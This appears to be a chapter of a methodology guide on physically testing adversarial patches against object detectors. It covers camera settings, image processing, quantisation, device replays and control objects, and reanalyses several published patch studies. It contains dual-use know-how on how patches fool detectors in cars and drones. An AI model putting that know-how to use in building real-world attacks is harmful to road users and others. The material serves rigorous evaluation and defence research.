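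Patch tests need some changes to these rules. The night bulletin puts the meter on the ground, but a patch usually stands upright, and the light on its face can be quite different from the ground reading. The bulletin also allows lamps from 3,500 to 5,500 kelvin (fairly warm white to nearly daylight). That range may be fine for a braking test with a dummy, but if white balance is fixed, the same patch would look noticeably more orange at 3,500 kelvin than at 5,500. Even two lamps with the same colour temperature can have different spectra and bring out different colours in the ink, so the record should include the lamp model.

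Euro NCAP also requires a plain background with no highly reflective surfaces or vehicle-like shapes. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) adds clutter, obstruction and glare as separate conditions. It makes sense to test patches in the same order, because a tester who starts with a cluttered street won't know whether the patch or a parked van behind it caused a failure.

### Locked and automatic settings

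Most deployed cameras adjust exposure, gain and white balance automatically, and the patch can trigger an adjustment. Suppose a mostly white patch fills a quarter of the frame. The camera shortens its exposure, the rest of the scene darkens, and the detector misses a pedestrian next to the patch. A plain white sheet might have caused the same miss.

Locking the camera settings isolates the effect of the pattern. The tester lets the automatic settings stabilise on the scene without the patch, then fixes those values and uses them for every capture with the patch, the control and the clean scene. On many embedded Linux devices, the tester can do this through libcamera, an open-source camera library with a single control for automatic exposure and gain. libcamera's *Design of Exposure and Gain controls* distinguishes between a lock, which stops the automatic values from updating, and a manual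 mode, which replaces them with the user's own. Manual values are better for a test that runs over several days, because the tester can enter the same numbers each day. The tester has to fix white balance separately, because libcamera applies manual colour gains only when automatic white balance is off.

The camera settings chosen for a test can affect a model's accuracy even without a patch. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,000 printed images under six lighting conditions, using 27 fixed combinations of exposure time, gain and aperture. The best single combination gave an average accuracy of 58.3%, while choosing the best combination afterwards for each image and model gave 77.3%. A sensible compromise for patch tests is to choose one combination for each lighting condition, check that the model works on the clean scene, and then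 keep the settings fixed.

Tests with automatic settings are still necessary, because a test with locked settings doesn't show what the deployed camera would do. Schack and colleagues tested a patch that failed when the image clipped, but a camera that could shorten its exposure might have avoided clipping, and the patch might have kept working. For the automatic series, the tester restores the device's normal settings, gives them time to settle, and logs the values for every frame. libcamera reports its colour temperature estimate for each frame, so the tester can check the log to see whether the patch shifted the white balance.

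The series with locked settings and the series with automatic settings are most useful together. If a patch works only with locked settings, the camera's adjustments probably remove its effect. If it works only with automatic settings, the adjustments probably cause the failures, and a control of the same size and average brightness should produce some of the same failures.

### Differences between identical captures

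Captures still vary when everything is locked. When Biton and colleagues repeatedly photographed an unchanged scene, about 90% of pixels differed between photographs from a stereo camera, 74% from an iPhone 16 and 72% from a dashboard camera. The largest change at any one pixel also varied between pairs of photographs from the same camera, from 33 to 78 brightness levels on the iPhone. The team attributed the differences to the environment, but sensor noise, image compression and automatic adjustments could also have contributed.

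Small differences between photographs can change a model's answer. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, photographed a water bottle twice, about a second apart, without touching the phone in between. MobileNetV2, a small classifier suited to phones, labelled one photograph "water bottle" and the other "bubble". When the team compared five phones, most of the images labelled correctly on one phone and incorrectly on another had low confidence scores, so a little noise was enough to change the label.

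A single photograph per position is weak evidence, especially if the model only narrowly gets the clean scene right. A tester can take 20 captures of the clean scene at each position before adding the patch. If the model fails on three of them, one failure with the patch in place is little evidence that the patch caused it.

### A screen on cardboard cut-outs

Bagley and colleagues built a rig that keeps most of these variables fixed while the patch changes. They attached a screen to life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The cut-outs never change their pose or clothing, and the screen can show one patch after another in the same place. The team recorded video from 2 to 9 m away, at angles of up to 45° to each side and up to 20° above and below. For each frame they took the detector's highest score for a person, then averaged the scores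 for each patch. A black screen and a patch of random noise served as baselines.

When the researchers switched to real people, they could match the poses only approximately, and they cautioned against comparing the scores frame by frame. On the cut-outs, their new patches worked better than an established design at most distances and angles. Detection generally weakened with distance even in the baseline tests, where the screen was blank or showed noise. Without those baselines, some of the decline would have looked like an effect of the attack.

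The results were erratic, however. The attacks generally weakened with distance, but their effect jumped sharply at some positions. Results across angles only roughly followed the expected V shape, with the lowest detection scores head-on. The team suggested that losses in the imaging process and ambient light might be responsible. A small change in distance could also shift how the pattern falls on the camera's pixels. To investigate these explanations, the tester would have to move the camera away, return it to the same mark and see whether the jump reappears. Adding positions a few centimetres on either side would show how wide the jump is. Averaging frames from one recording can't settle the question, because they share the same position and light.

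Like other tests on a screen, this rig is better for comparing patches than for predicting how a printed patch would perform under a street lamp. The cut-outs are also flat, so viewing them from the side narrows the whole figure as well as the patch.

### A benchmark that changed with the setup

The best evidence that capture choices can change a study's conclusions comes from research that did not involve attacks. Baek and colleagues tested a method called Lens on ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a benchmark made up of their photographs of printed images. Lens takes pictures at several camera settings and keeps the one that gives the model the highest confidence. Across 12 model configurations, average accuracy was 34.2% with the camera's automatic exposure and 59.8% with Lens.

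Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, re-created the benchmark with 20 of the same source images. They worked in a dark room with the camera 21 cm from the print, using five light levels and the same 27 manual combinations. They then varied only the size of the printed image and the camera's zoom. The table shows average accuracy for the same 20 images and 12 model configurations, along with the width of one sample image in pixels.

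| Setup | Sample image width | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 278 | 28.43% | 49.03% |
| Small print, 28 mm lens setting | 310 | 53.89% | 52.33% |
| Small print, 70 mm lens setting | 840 | 60.94% | 59.50% |
| Large print, 28 mm lens setting | 1,925 | 86.31% | 85.08% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 5,185 | 87.61% | 87.00% |

Print size and zoom together changed accuracy under automatic exposure by 34 percentage points, and print size had a much larger effect than zoom. The small prints were only about 2 cm wide for a typical image and had lost fine detail on paper, which zooming in couldn't restore. The number of pixels in the capture probably matters less, since many of these classifiers shrink their input to a few hundred pixels. It is better to count those captured pixels than to calculate them from the lens's markings. Zooming from 28 to 70 mm should enlarge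 the image 2.5 times, but the sample image grew 2.7 times, perhaps because the marked focal length is less reliable at such a short distance.

Lens lost its advantage over automatic exposure in all four new setups. Automatic exposure scored higher by less than two points, which means little with 20 images. The team also photographed four scale replicas (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three kinds of lighting, and automatic exposure averaged 62.50% against 51.39% for Lens. This is weak support, because with only 12 combinations of object and light, one different answer changes a model's score by more than eight points.

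Exposure still mattered. Choosing the best of the 27 settings afterwards for each image and model gave accuracies of 79.17% to 95.75% in the new setups. Some of that gain is probably luck, because each model had 27 chances to get each image right.

Yuan and colleagues could not determine why the published advantage disappeared. The original protocol isn't fully public, and they used a different camera, lens and lamps. Even their closest reconstruction, with the small print and the 28 mm setting, was much easier for the models than the original. One of their hypotheses is that a camera that sets its exposure for the whole frame may leave a small print on a large white page too dark. A patch mounted on a white board could have the same problem.

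Attack tests depend on the same printing, lighting, capture and cropping steps. Two laboratories could print the same patch file, test the same model and report very different success rates because one printed the patch larger or stood closer. The clean check can't correct for a capture that blurs the patch's pattern but leaves the object recognisable. If the gap between two exposure methods can shrink from 21 points to nothing, the gap between two patches might too. The study doesn't show how large that effect would be for patches, or in which direction it would go. A laboratory should therefore repeat the comparison in at least one more setup, with a different print size or camera distance, before claiming that one patch is stronger than another.

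## Running the test on the deployed device

After the sensor captures the scene, a deployed device processes the image in about ten more steps before it reports a sign or a person. Any of these steps can change a patch's effect, but many physical tests include only a few. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers in a moving car used an iPhone to film a pedestrian with a printed patch, then ran the same detectors on the footage as in their digital experiments. The detector missed the pedestrian with the patch but not with a blank sheet of paper. Like the 2017 drive-by tests, this one did not use the car's own camera or computer.

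The table follows one image through the device pipeline.

| Step | How it can weaken an attack | How it can strengthen an attack | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data (one colour per pixel) | Noise hides fine parts of the pattern | Noise makes the real object harder to recognise | Raw frames, if the device can save them |
| Demosaicing (estimating each pixel's two missing colours) | Blends small coloured details | Adds false colours at sharp edges | Camera firmware version |
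| Tone mapping (fitting bright and dark areas into the output range) | Flattens contrast within the patch | Raises the contrast of a patch in shade | Mode, and whether it changes from frame to frame |
| Sharpening | Adds halos that alter the pattern | Exaggerates the pattern's edges | Sharpening and noise-reduction strength |
| Compression | Discards fine detail and some colour | Degrades the real object too | Format, quality and decoder |
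| Resizing | Averages the pattern away | Removes detail that identifies the real object | Sizes before and after, cropping, padding and method |
| Reduced-precision arithmetic | Rounds off the patch's smaller effects | Tips a borderline correct answer into an error | Number format, scales and calibration images |
| Compiled model | Changes the order of calculations and the rounding | Does the same, in the attacker's favour | Model file, software versions and the processor actually used |
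| Confidence threshold | A low threshold keeps a weakened detection | A high threshold discards it | The threshold and all scores before it |
| Removal of duplicate boxes | A second box on the object survives | A false box displaces the correct one | Overlap limit, and boxes before and after |
| Tracking | Bridges a few missed frames | Carries an error into later frames | Track numbers, and rules for starting and dropping a track |

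### Image processing and compression

The steps from demosaicing to sharpening usually run on an image signal processor (ISP), a dedicated circuit in the camera or the main chip. They run one after another, so errors and information loss can build up, as *FreqAdapt* (2026) points out. Different ISPs can produce different images from the same raw data.

Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, measured how much that difference affects an attack. They photographed images on a monitor, added near-invisible changes to the raw data, and ran the result through each of four ISPs (two hardware and two simple software versions) and then the same classifier. Changes designed for one ISP produced the attacker's chosen label on that ISP 93.5% to 98.2% of the time. On the other ISPs, they caused an error of any kind, which is easier to achieve, only 14.5% to 40.4% of the time,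 with one exception of 94.3% between the two software ISPs. A patch has much stronger colours than these changes, so it may transfer better.

Printed patches also give very different results on different cameras. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues used six cameras to photograph a person carrying each patch, then ran the same YOLOv5 detector on every photograph. The table shows the percentage of photographs in which the detector missed the person. AdvPatch is an established design from 2019.

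| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AdvPatch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| New patch, designed without a simulated ISP | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| New patch, designed with one | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 |

A tester with only the iPhone would have called AdvPatch harmless. But each percentage comes from only 20 photographs, five from each of four sessions. The cameras also differ in lens and sensor, so the ISP may not explain the whole gap.

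Some of Wei and colleagues' results conflict with their conclusion that ISPs inherently weaken attacks. When they changed only simulated ISP settings, AdvPatch's success rate rose from 19.7% to between 22.9% and 38.3%. At the setting that gave 38.3%, the rate for random noise also rose, from 7.3% to 14.9%, but AdvPatch's lead over noise still grew from 12.4 to 23.4 percentage points.

JPEG compression had a similar effect. When the team applied it to the photographs as a possible defence, the success rate of the patch designed without a simulated ISP rose from 70.0% to 90.8%, while the rate for the strongest patch fell slightly, from 95.8% to 93.3%. If the deployed device passes uncompressed frames to its model, a tester who saves the frames as JPEGs and analyses them later could therefore overestimate or underestimate a patch's success rate.

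### Resizing the 15-pixel patch

Most detectors need an input of fixed size, often much smaller than the camera's frame. In the earlier example, a 0.3 m patch at 20 m spanned 15 pixels. If the device shrinks the frame from 2,560 to 640 pixels wide, the patch spans 15 / 4 = 3.75 pixels. If the height shrinks equally, the patch covers about 14 pixels instead of 225, and most of its pattern is averaged away. The camera would have to be 5 m away for the patch to span 15 pixels of the model's input.

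The resizing method matters as well as the final image size. Squeezing a 1,920 × 1,080 frame into a 640 × 640 square makes the 15-pixel patch 5 pixels wide and almost 9 high, while cropping the centre of the frame at full resolution keeps all 15 pixels if the patch is inside the crop. Averaging neighbouring pixels smooths the pattern, but picking every fourth pixel can keep strong colours and scramble their arrangement. The easiest way to check is to save the exact input array that the model receives and view it as an image.

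### Eight-bit arithmetic

Researchers usually design patches on models that use 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32). Embedded devices often use 16-bit numbers (FP16) or 8-bit integers (INT8) to save time and memory. Converting a model to a coarser format is called quantisation. For 8 bits, a common formula is

$$
q = \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right) + z,\ -128,\ 127\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(q - z)
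$$

where *x* is the original value, *q* is the stored integer, *s* is the scale, or step size, *z* is the integer that represents zero, and *x̂* is the value the model effectively uses. The clip function limits *q* to the 256 available integers.

Suppose the scale *s* is 0.05 and the zero point *z* is 10. A value of 1.26 is stored as round(25.2) + 10 = 35, which represents 1.25. If a patch raises the value to 1.27, the stored integer is still 35 and the change disappears. If the patch raises it to 1.28, the integer becomes 36, which represents 1.30, so a change of 0.02 has grown to 0.05. A value of 9 clips to 127, which represents only 5.85.

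*Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) distinguishes static quantisation, which uses a small set of calibration images to fix the ranges of the model's internal values beforehand, from dynamic quantisation, which sets those ranges as the model runs. With static quantisation, a patch could produce larger internal values than any calibration image did, and clipping them to the fixed range would remove part of the patch's effect.

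Quantisation can also break a model completely. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) put a cucumber detector on a Raspberry Pi, and the fully quantised INT8 version detected nothing in any image. Its output used a single step size of 7.71 for both box coordinates (up to 640) and confidence scores (up to 1), so a confidence of 0.85, only 0.11 of a step, rounded to zero. Better calibration couldn't have helped, because coordinates up to 640 need a step of at least 640 / 255 = 2.5, and 0.85 rounds to zero at any step above 1.7. The team had to leave the last part of the model in FP32. A patch test that didn't also check the INT8 detector on clean images would have recorded a 100% attack success rate.

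Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, found that INT8 and FP32 versions of two standard classifiers disagreed on the top label for 8.0% and 6.8% of ordinary images. Errors this small are harder to notice, so the check on clean images has to use the version on the device.

In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) designed patches on 32-bit classifiers and tested them on quantised ones. LAVAN and GAP are two established patch attacks. The first two quantised classifiers used dynamic quantisation, and the third used calibrated ranges.

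| Classifier | Attack | Success at 32 bits | Success at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | LAVAN | 86.43% | 84.03% |
| ResNet-56 | GAP | 84.40% | 82.40% |
| VGG-16 | LAVAN | 87.17% | 71.58% |
| VGG-16 | GAP | 95.79% | 41.78% |
| Swin-S | LAVAN | 91.80% | 62.11% |
| Swin-S | GAP | 85.32% | 59.84% |

The loss ranges from 2 to 54 percentage points, so an FP32 result is a poor guide to how a particular patch will perform on an INT8 device. Guesmi and colleagues are right that quantisation is not a reliable defence, but their conclusion that it does not significantly weaken patches is too strong for VGG-16 and Swin-S. They used only digital images, and an attacker who designed the patch for the quantised model might lose less.

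### The same model on different devices

Cidon and colleagues made an early attempt to separate the causes of differences between devices. When five phones photographed the same images on a screen, 14% to 17% of the images got a correct label from at least one phone and an incorrect label from another. The team then varied one step at a time. Switching between two programs for converting raw photographs, which stood in for ISPs, produced the same kind of inconsistency on 14.1% of images. The figure was 9.7% across four compression formats and 7.6% across three JPEG quality levels. When five phones ran the model on identical files, only 0.64% of the labels were inconsistent. These inconsistencies came from differences in how the phones decoded JPEGs, and they disappeared when the team used PNG files.

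More recent tests also suggest that the processor often matters little. Kaur and colleagues ran the same 50 captures on a laptop, a Raspberry Pi and a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots. In FP32, the Jetson's boxes matched the laptop's exactly. After the team compiled the model to FP16 with NVIDIA's TensorRT software, the boxes moved by an average of 0.69 pixels. The detector's object outlines were less stable. The Pi's outlines overlapped the laptop's by 82% on average and 45% in the worst case.

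Agreement at one stage of the conversion doesn't guarantee agreement overall. *PanoDent-KD* (2026) compared a dental X-ray detector's outputs at three stages between the desktop and a Jetson. The last comparison, on the Jetson itself, passed every check, but the two earlier comparisons failed.

INT8 may be more consistent between devices than FP32, because adding integers involves no rounding. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that INT8 outputs were identical on Raspberry Pis with different processors. In FP32, switching the software that ran a small classifier changed the exact output for all 1,000 images but none of the labels. But in *MLVC* (2026), a study of video compression, INT8 outputs differed across Apple, Intel and Qualcomm devices running different software.

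Testers also need to check which software ran. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested a faster backend and got no error message, but they found in their logs that the model had run on the default one. They had to discard those runs as evidence.

Two machines can get similar overall scores while giving different answers to many of the questions. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) compared language models, not vision models, on a Mac and a small embedded board. One model answered 224 of 1,999 questions differently on the two machines. One machine alone was right on 79 of those and the other alone on 59, so their scores differed by only 20 questions. A patch tester should likewise compare the outputs frame by frame.

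None of these comparisons involved a patch, and there is little direct evidence about patches on embedded devices. *DAP* (Guesmi, 2024) reports a success rate of 82.28% in digital tests and 65% in physical tests on smart cameras with onboard processing. But the digital tests used YOLOv7 and the physical ones used YOLOv3-tiny, so the gap doesn't show what the device contributed. In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) designed patches to take control of small drones, but validated them on a public model and dataset.

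### From scores to tracked objects

If a patch lowers a pedestrian's confidence score from 0.90 to 0.40, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.25. According to the project page for *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, the experiments used a threshold of 0.25, YOLOv5's official setting, but the paper's main table of digital results gives 0.001. If the tester logs every score, anyone can recalculate the success rate for another threshold.

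Detectors often put several boxes on one object. Many devices keep the box with the highest score and remove others whose overlap with it (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover) exceeds a set limit. A patch that produces extra boxes can lower a detector's average precision without hiding anyone. In the digital tests by Wei and colleagues, a patch called T-SEA cut the detector's average precision to 21.2, compared with 37.7 for the team's own patch, but hid fewer people (44.5% compared with 54.4%). On the six real cameras, T-SEA almost never hid anyone.

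Some cars track objects through missed frames and also store a sign after it leaves the camera's view. An attack on a tracker can also succeed without hiding the object. A drone that follows a person often judges distance by the size of the person's bounding box. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used a patterned umbrella to shrink that box, so the drone flew closer to compensate. A log that recorded only "person detected" would not have shown the attack.

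### Timing, heat and power

A slower device also processes fewer frames per second. In *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), the same detector ran at 24.3 frames per second on a Jetson Orin Nano and 65.4 on the more powerful AGX Orin. On a vehicle moving at 10 m/s, the Nano would process an image every 41 cm and the AGX Orin every 15 cm. If the tracker drops an object after three missed frames, the patch has to hide the object for about 1.2 m of travel on the Nano but less than 0.5 m on the AGX Orin.

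When frames arrive faster than the model can process them, some devices drop the extra frames and others queue them. Dropping leaves gaps in the model's input, while a queue makes the machine react to an increasingly old view. The tester can tell which is happening by logging each frame's number and the times of its capture, start of processing and final output.

Average speed isn't enough on its own because it can hide slow frames. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) measured one model while other software competed for memory or storage. The average processing times were almost the same, at 1.47 and 1.49 ms, but the slowest 1% of frames took at least about 1.6 ms under memory load and 2.3 ms under storage load. Saving video during a patch test also puts load on the storage, so the tester should check that recording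 doesn't cause dropped frames.

The machine's normal software should be running during the test, because it can slow the vision model. In *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026), a drone's vision model ran 5.5 times per second on its own and 4.7 times per second when the flight controller ran on the same computer.

Heat slows some devices partway through a test. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) reports that a Raspberry Pi running a model that handles images and text began throttling, or lowering its clock speed to avoid overheating, after 14 to 17 minutes. Output eventually slowed by about 24%. A Jetson in the same study stayed at or below 65 °C, and Kaur and colleagues saw no throttling on an older Pi in 30 minutes. Because results vary this much, the tester has to measure the actual device in its own casing.

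As with printed copies, control and patch trials should alternate, so that a hot device's lower frame rate isn't mistaken for an effect of the patch. Warming up the device until its temperature and frame rate settle also helps.

Power modes and throttling usually change how long a calculation takes, not its result. Kaur and colleagues got identical measurements from the Jetson in its 7 W and 15 W modes, though the 7 W run took 2.4 times as long. In *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* (2026), lowering a Pi's clock speed by 25% cut the frame rate by about 15% and left the outputs identical. These timing effects therefore show up in live tests but can disappear when the tester replays saved frames with no time limit.

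### Live runs and replays

Comparing a live run with two replays can show where a difference arises. During the live run, the tester saves every frame as it leaves the ISP, the resized array that enters the model, and all the outputs. The images need a lossless format because JPEG compression could change the result. The tester then replays the saved frames, first on the same device with the camera disconnected and then through the original FP32 model on a desktop computer.

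| Live run | Device replay | Desktop replay | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Error | Error | The captured pattern affects the original model too |
| Error | Error | Correct | Resizing, quantisation or compilation on the device |
| Error | Correct | Correct | Dropped frames, delays or the tracker's earlier state |
| Correct | Error | Error | Frames that the live run skipped, or damage from recording |
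| Correct | Correct | Error | The device's resizing or arithmetic weakens the attack |

Suppose the live device processes 100 frames and misses the sign in 70 of them. The device replay misses it in the same 70, but the desktop replay misses it in only 30. Timing can't explain the difference, because the device produced the same results without the camera. The tester then runs the desktop model on the resized arrays saved on the device. If the misses rise to 70, the resizing caused the difference. If they stay at 30, the cause is quantisation or compilation, and running an FP32 version on the device would help separate the two.

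The tester should replay the clean and control recordings in the same way, since the device might make the extra 40 errors even without the patch. Running each replay twice is also worthwhile. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes one operation that gave identical results in 10,000 runs on NVIDIA hardware but three different results on AMD hardware. If the device tracks objects, its tracker has to start each replay in the same state as in the live run.

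These replays start after the ISP, so they can't show whether it weakened the patch. If the attack fails in all three, the pattern may never have reached the model intact. Testing the ISP separately, as Phan and colleagues did, requires the raw sensor data and a way to feed it through different ISPs or settings. Many finished products allow neither. On those, the tester can only compare the processed frames with a photograph of the patch from a second camera.

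## Baselines and control objects

A device may miss a pedestrian wearing a patch for reasons unrelated to the optimised pattern. It may have been close to missing that pedestrian anyway. The patch may have covered the part of the body the detector relies on, as a sheet of plain card would have. Or the detector may perform poorly when any unfamiliar object is in the scene. Testers can check these explanations by repeating the trial with a different object, or with none.

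| Rival explanation | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system was already failing | No object | Whether adding any object would cause failures |
| The object hid the target | Blank object of the same size | Whether any busy pattern would do more harm than a blank one |
| Any busy, unfamiliar object would do | Random pattern of the same size | Whether the patch's general design matters, apart from its optimised details |
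| Any object of this design would do | The unoptimised design, at the same size | Whether a blank object would do as much harm |

The last three are size-matched controls, which should also match the patch in position, paper, finish and mounting. Random patterns should not be too fine, because fine noise disappears at a distance. In the earlier example, each camera pixel at 20 m blended a block of 20 by 20 design pixels. Averaging 400 random values removes about 95% of their contrast, so the camera would record an almost plain grey square. Noise made of larger blocks, about as coarse as the shapes in the patch, keeps more of its contrast.

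An upside-down copy of the patch is another useful control, because it keeps every colour and shape. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, photographed people holding printed posters at 15 locations. Their best patch worked poorly upside down, which suggests that the detectors responded to the specific pattern and not just to its colours or level of detail. But if a patch keeps some of its effect upside down, this control will make the attack look weaker than it is.

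Each trial should contain only one test object. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, warn that patches in the same scene can interfere with one another, which makes it hard to isolate each patch's effect.

### How much an ordinary object can do

An object can disrupt detection of a target without covering it. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) reports tests of a strong detector on photographs with an object copied in from another photograph. Adding an elephant to a living room made the detector stop finding a cup and a book elsewhere in the picture and relabel a chair as a couch.

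In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) added random patterns to aerial images, either on or beside a car, and measured how much each pattern lowered the detector's objectness score, its confidence that an object is there. In one set of results, the reduction was 0.29 for random patterns on the car and 0.22 for those beside it, so covering the car can't explain the whole effect.

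A plain object that covers the target can be very disruptive. Wu and colleagues digitally pasted patches onto people in photographs. The table shows the average precision for detecting the people, and how much of the optimised patch's effect a grey patch of the same size achieved.

| Detector | No patch | Random pattern | Grey patch | Optimised patch | Grey patch's share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
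| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 18.1 | 25% |
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 10.7 | 29% |
| Faster R-CNN (R50-FPN) | 82.2 | 59.8 | 50.0 | 21.5 | 53% |
| Faster R-CNN (R50-C4) | 78.7 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 21.1 | 57% |

The grey patch degraded every detector's performance more than the random-noise patch did, so a tester who used only random noise as a control would overestimate the contribution of the optimised pattern.

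Results also depend on what the patch covers. In a second digital test by Wu and colleagues, a grey patch cut average precision for aeroplanes from 77.5 to 3.0, so an optimised patch could lower it almost no further. For horses, average precision was 22.7 with the grey patch and 27.9 with a patch optimised on horses, so the optimised patch hid them less well. For television sets, the grey patch reduced average precision only from 75.4 to 61.8, while a patch optimised on people reduced it to 12.4.

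Without a control, a drop in score can make an attack seem to transfer to a new model better than it does. When Bagley and colleagues tested their attack on YOLOv5x, the score fell from 100 to 78. Random noise alone lowered it to 88, so the pattern was responsible for only about half of the drop. On YOLOv2, the attack's original target, noise accounted for a tenth of the drop.

A control can help test whether an attack's success has a simpler explanation. FCOS, a detector that estimates how close each point is to the centre of an object, often missed people holding Wu and colleagues' posters. The team suspected that this was because the posters covered the person's centre. But unoptimised posters didn't fool FCOS, so covering the centre can't have been enough.

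*Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) compared a printed patch with a random pattern of the same size and shape on two toy cars. The patch succeeded 95.9% of the time and the random pattern 3.7%. A random pattern can easily hide part of a car, but it will rarely produce one particular wrong label. Controls therefore probably matter most when the attack only has to make the detector miss an object.

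A tester can't assume that a control will behave the same way in a new setting. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), unoptimised patterns harmed a person detector almost as much as optimised ones on one dataset. On another, the detector easily found people wearing the unoptimised patterns but failed with the optimised ones. The optimisation method also changed between the experiments, so the images may not be the only reason for the difference. Tests on robots need controls too, since unoptimised patches made simulated robots fail more often in both *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026).

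### A white square against three patches

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, compared optimised patches with a blank one. They ran YOLOv2 on an embedded device, an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier with an attached camera, and tried to stop the model from detecting a green vase. They locked the focus, exposure time and white balance, and fixed the camera 5 inches from a Plexiglas sheet.

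The vase stood 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 inches behind the sheet. A 2-inch paper square went on the sheet, either in the centre or slightly to the right, and the light came from a halogen or an LED bulb, giving 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 conditions. In each condition, the researchers captured 500 frames with each of three optimised patches and 500 with a square of white paper. Because the scene was motionless, these frames are not independent trials. The researchers also recorded the vase with no patch, but only in its central position, and reused those counts for the off-centre conditions, so the 20 conditions have only 10 distinct baselines.

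Their score is the average fall in the detection rate:

$$
S(P, E) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{f_{\emptyset,e} - f_{P,e}}{n}
$$

Here *P* is the patch, *E* is the set of conditions, *n* is the number of frames per condition (500), *f*<sub>∅,*e*</sub> is the number of detections without a patch in condition *e*, and *f*<sub>*P*,*e*</sub> is the number with it. The score is 1 if the detector finds the vase in every frame without the patch and in no frame with it. A negative score means the patch made detection more frequent.

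The researchers trained the patch called Composite on two collections of images. With the halogen bulb, the patch in the centre and the vase at 10 inches, YOLOv2 detected the bare vase in all 500 frames and the vase behind the patch in none, so the score is (500 − 0) / 500 = 1. With the LED and the vase at 1 inch, YOLOv2 never detected the bare vase but made 419 detections with the patch in place, so the score is (0 − 419) / 500 = −0.84. With the white square instead of the patch, it detected the vase in all 500 frames. The researchers suggest that YOLOv2 has difficulty detecting very large objects, and that partly covering one somehow gives it enough context to recognise the object.

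Another patch, ImageNet (CxO), shows a flaw in how detections were counted. In the same LED condition it produced 955 detections in 500 frames, because YOLOv2 usually detected the vase twice per frame. That gives a score of −1.91, although a drop in detection rate can't be lower than −1. Counting at most one detection per frame would raise this patch's overall score from 0.424 to about 0.47.

Over all 20 conditions, the Composite patch scored highest at 0.536. The white square scored 0.241, and the third patch, ImageNet (O), scored 0.135. Without the white square for comparison, ImageNet (O) would have looked like a weak but working attack, even though it hid the vase less well than blank paper did.

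Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's score can be low either because the attack is poor or because the detector often misses the object without a patch. With the halogen bulb and the vase at 15 inches, YOLOv2 found the bare vase in only 298 of 500 frames. The Composite patch hid the vase in every frame but scored 0.60, the same as a patch that allows 202 detections in 500 frames on a detector that never misses. In their slides, the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell at this distance whether the attack or the model is responsible. Even a perfect patch could score no more than 0.78 overall, the average detection rate without a patch.

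The published counts allow a stricter comparison. The last two columns of the table use only the 12 of 20 conditions in which YOLOv2 found the bare vase in at least 499 of the 500 frames.

| Object | Published score | Score minus the white square's | Frames missed, 12 reliable conditions | Difference from the white square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.536 | +0.295 | 67% | +10 points |
| ImageNet (CxO) | 0.424 | +0.183 | 68% | +11 points |
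| White square | 0.241 | 0 | 57% | 0 |
| ImageNet (O) | 0.135 | −0.106 | 43% | −14 points |

The best patch's lead over blank paper shrinks from about 30 points to 10, and the top two patches become almost equal. More than half of Composite's original lead came from the 1-inch conditions, where the detector rarely or never found the bare vase. The patch led there mostly because it raised detection less than the white square did.

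Geometry helps explain why blank paper did so well. A 2-inch square 5 inches from the lens hides an area 2 × 20 / 5 = 8 inches wide when the vase is 15 inches behind the sheet, but only 2.4 inches wide when the vase is 1 inch behind. At 15 and 20 inches, the white square alone hid the vase in every frame in six of the eight conditions. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero also suspected that the squares were covering most of the vase at these distances, and called for further tests. A patch fixed to the target would avoid this problem, because it covers the same share of the target at any distance.

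### Net attack success

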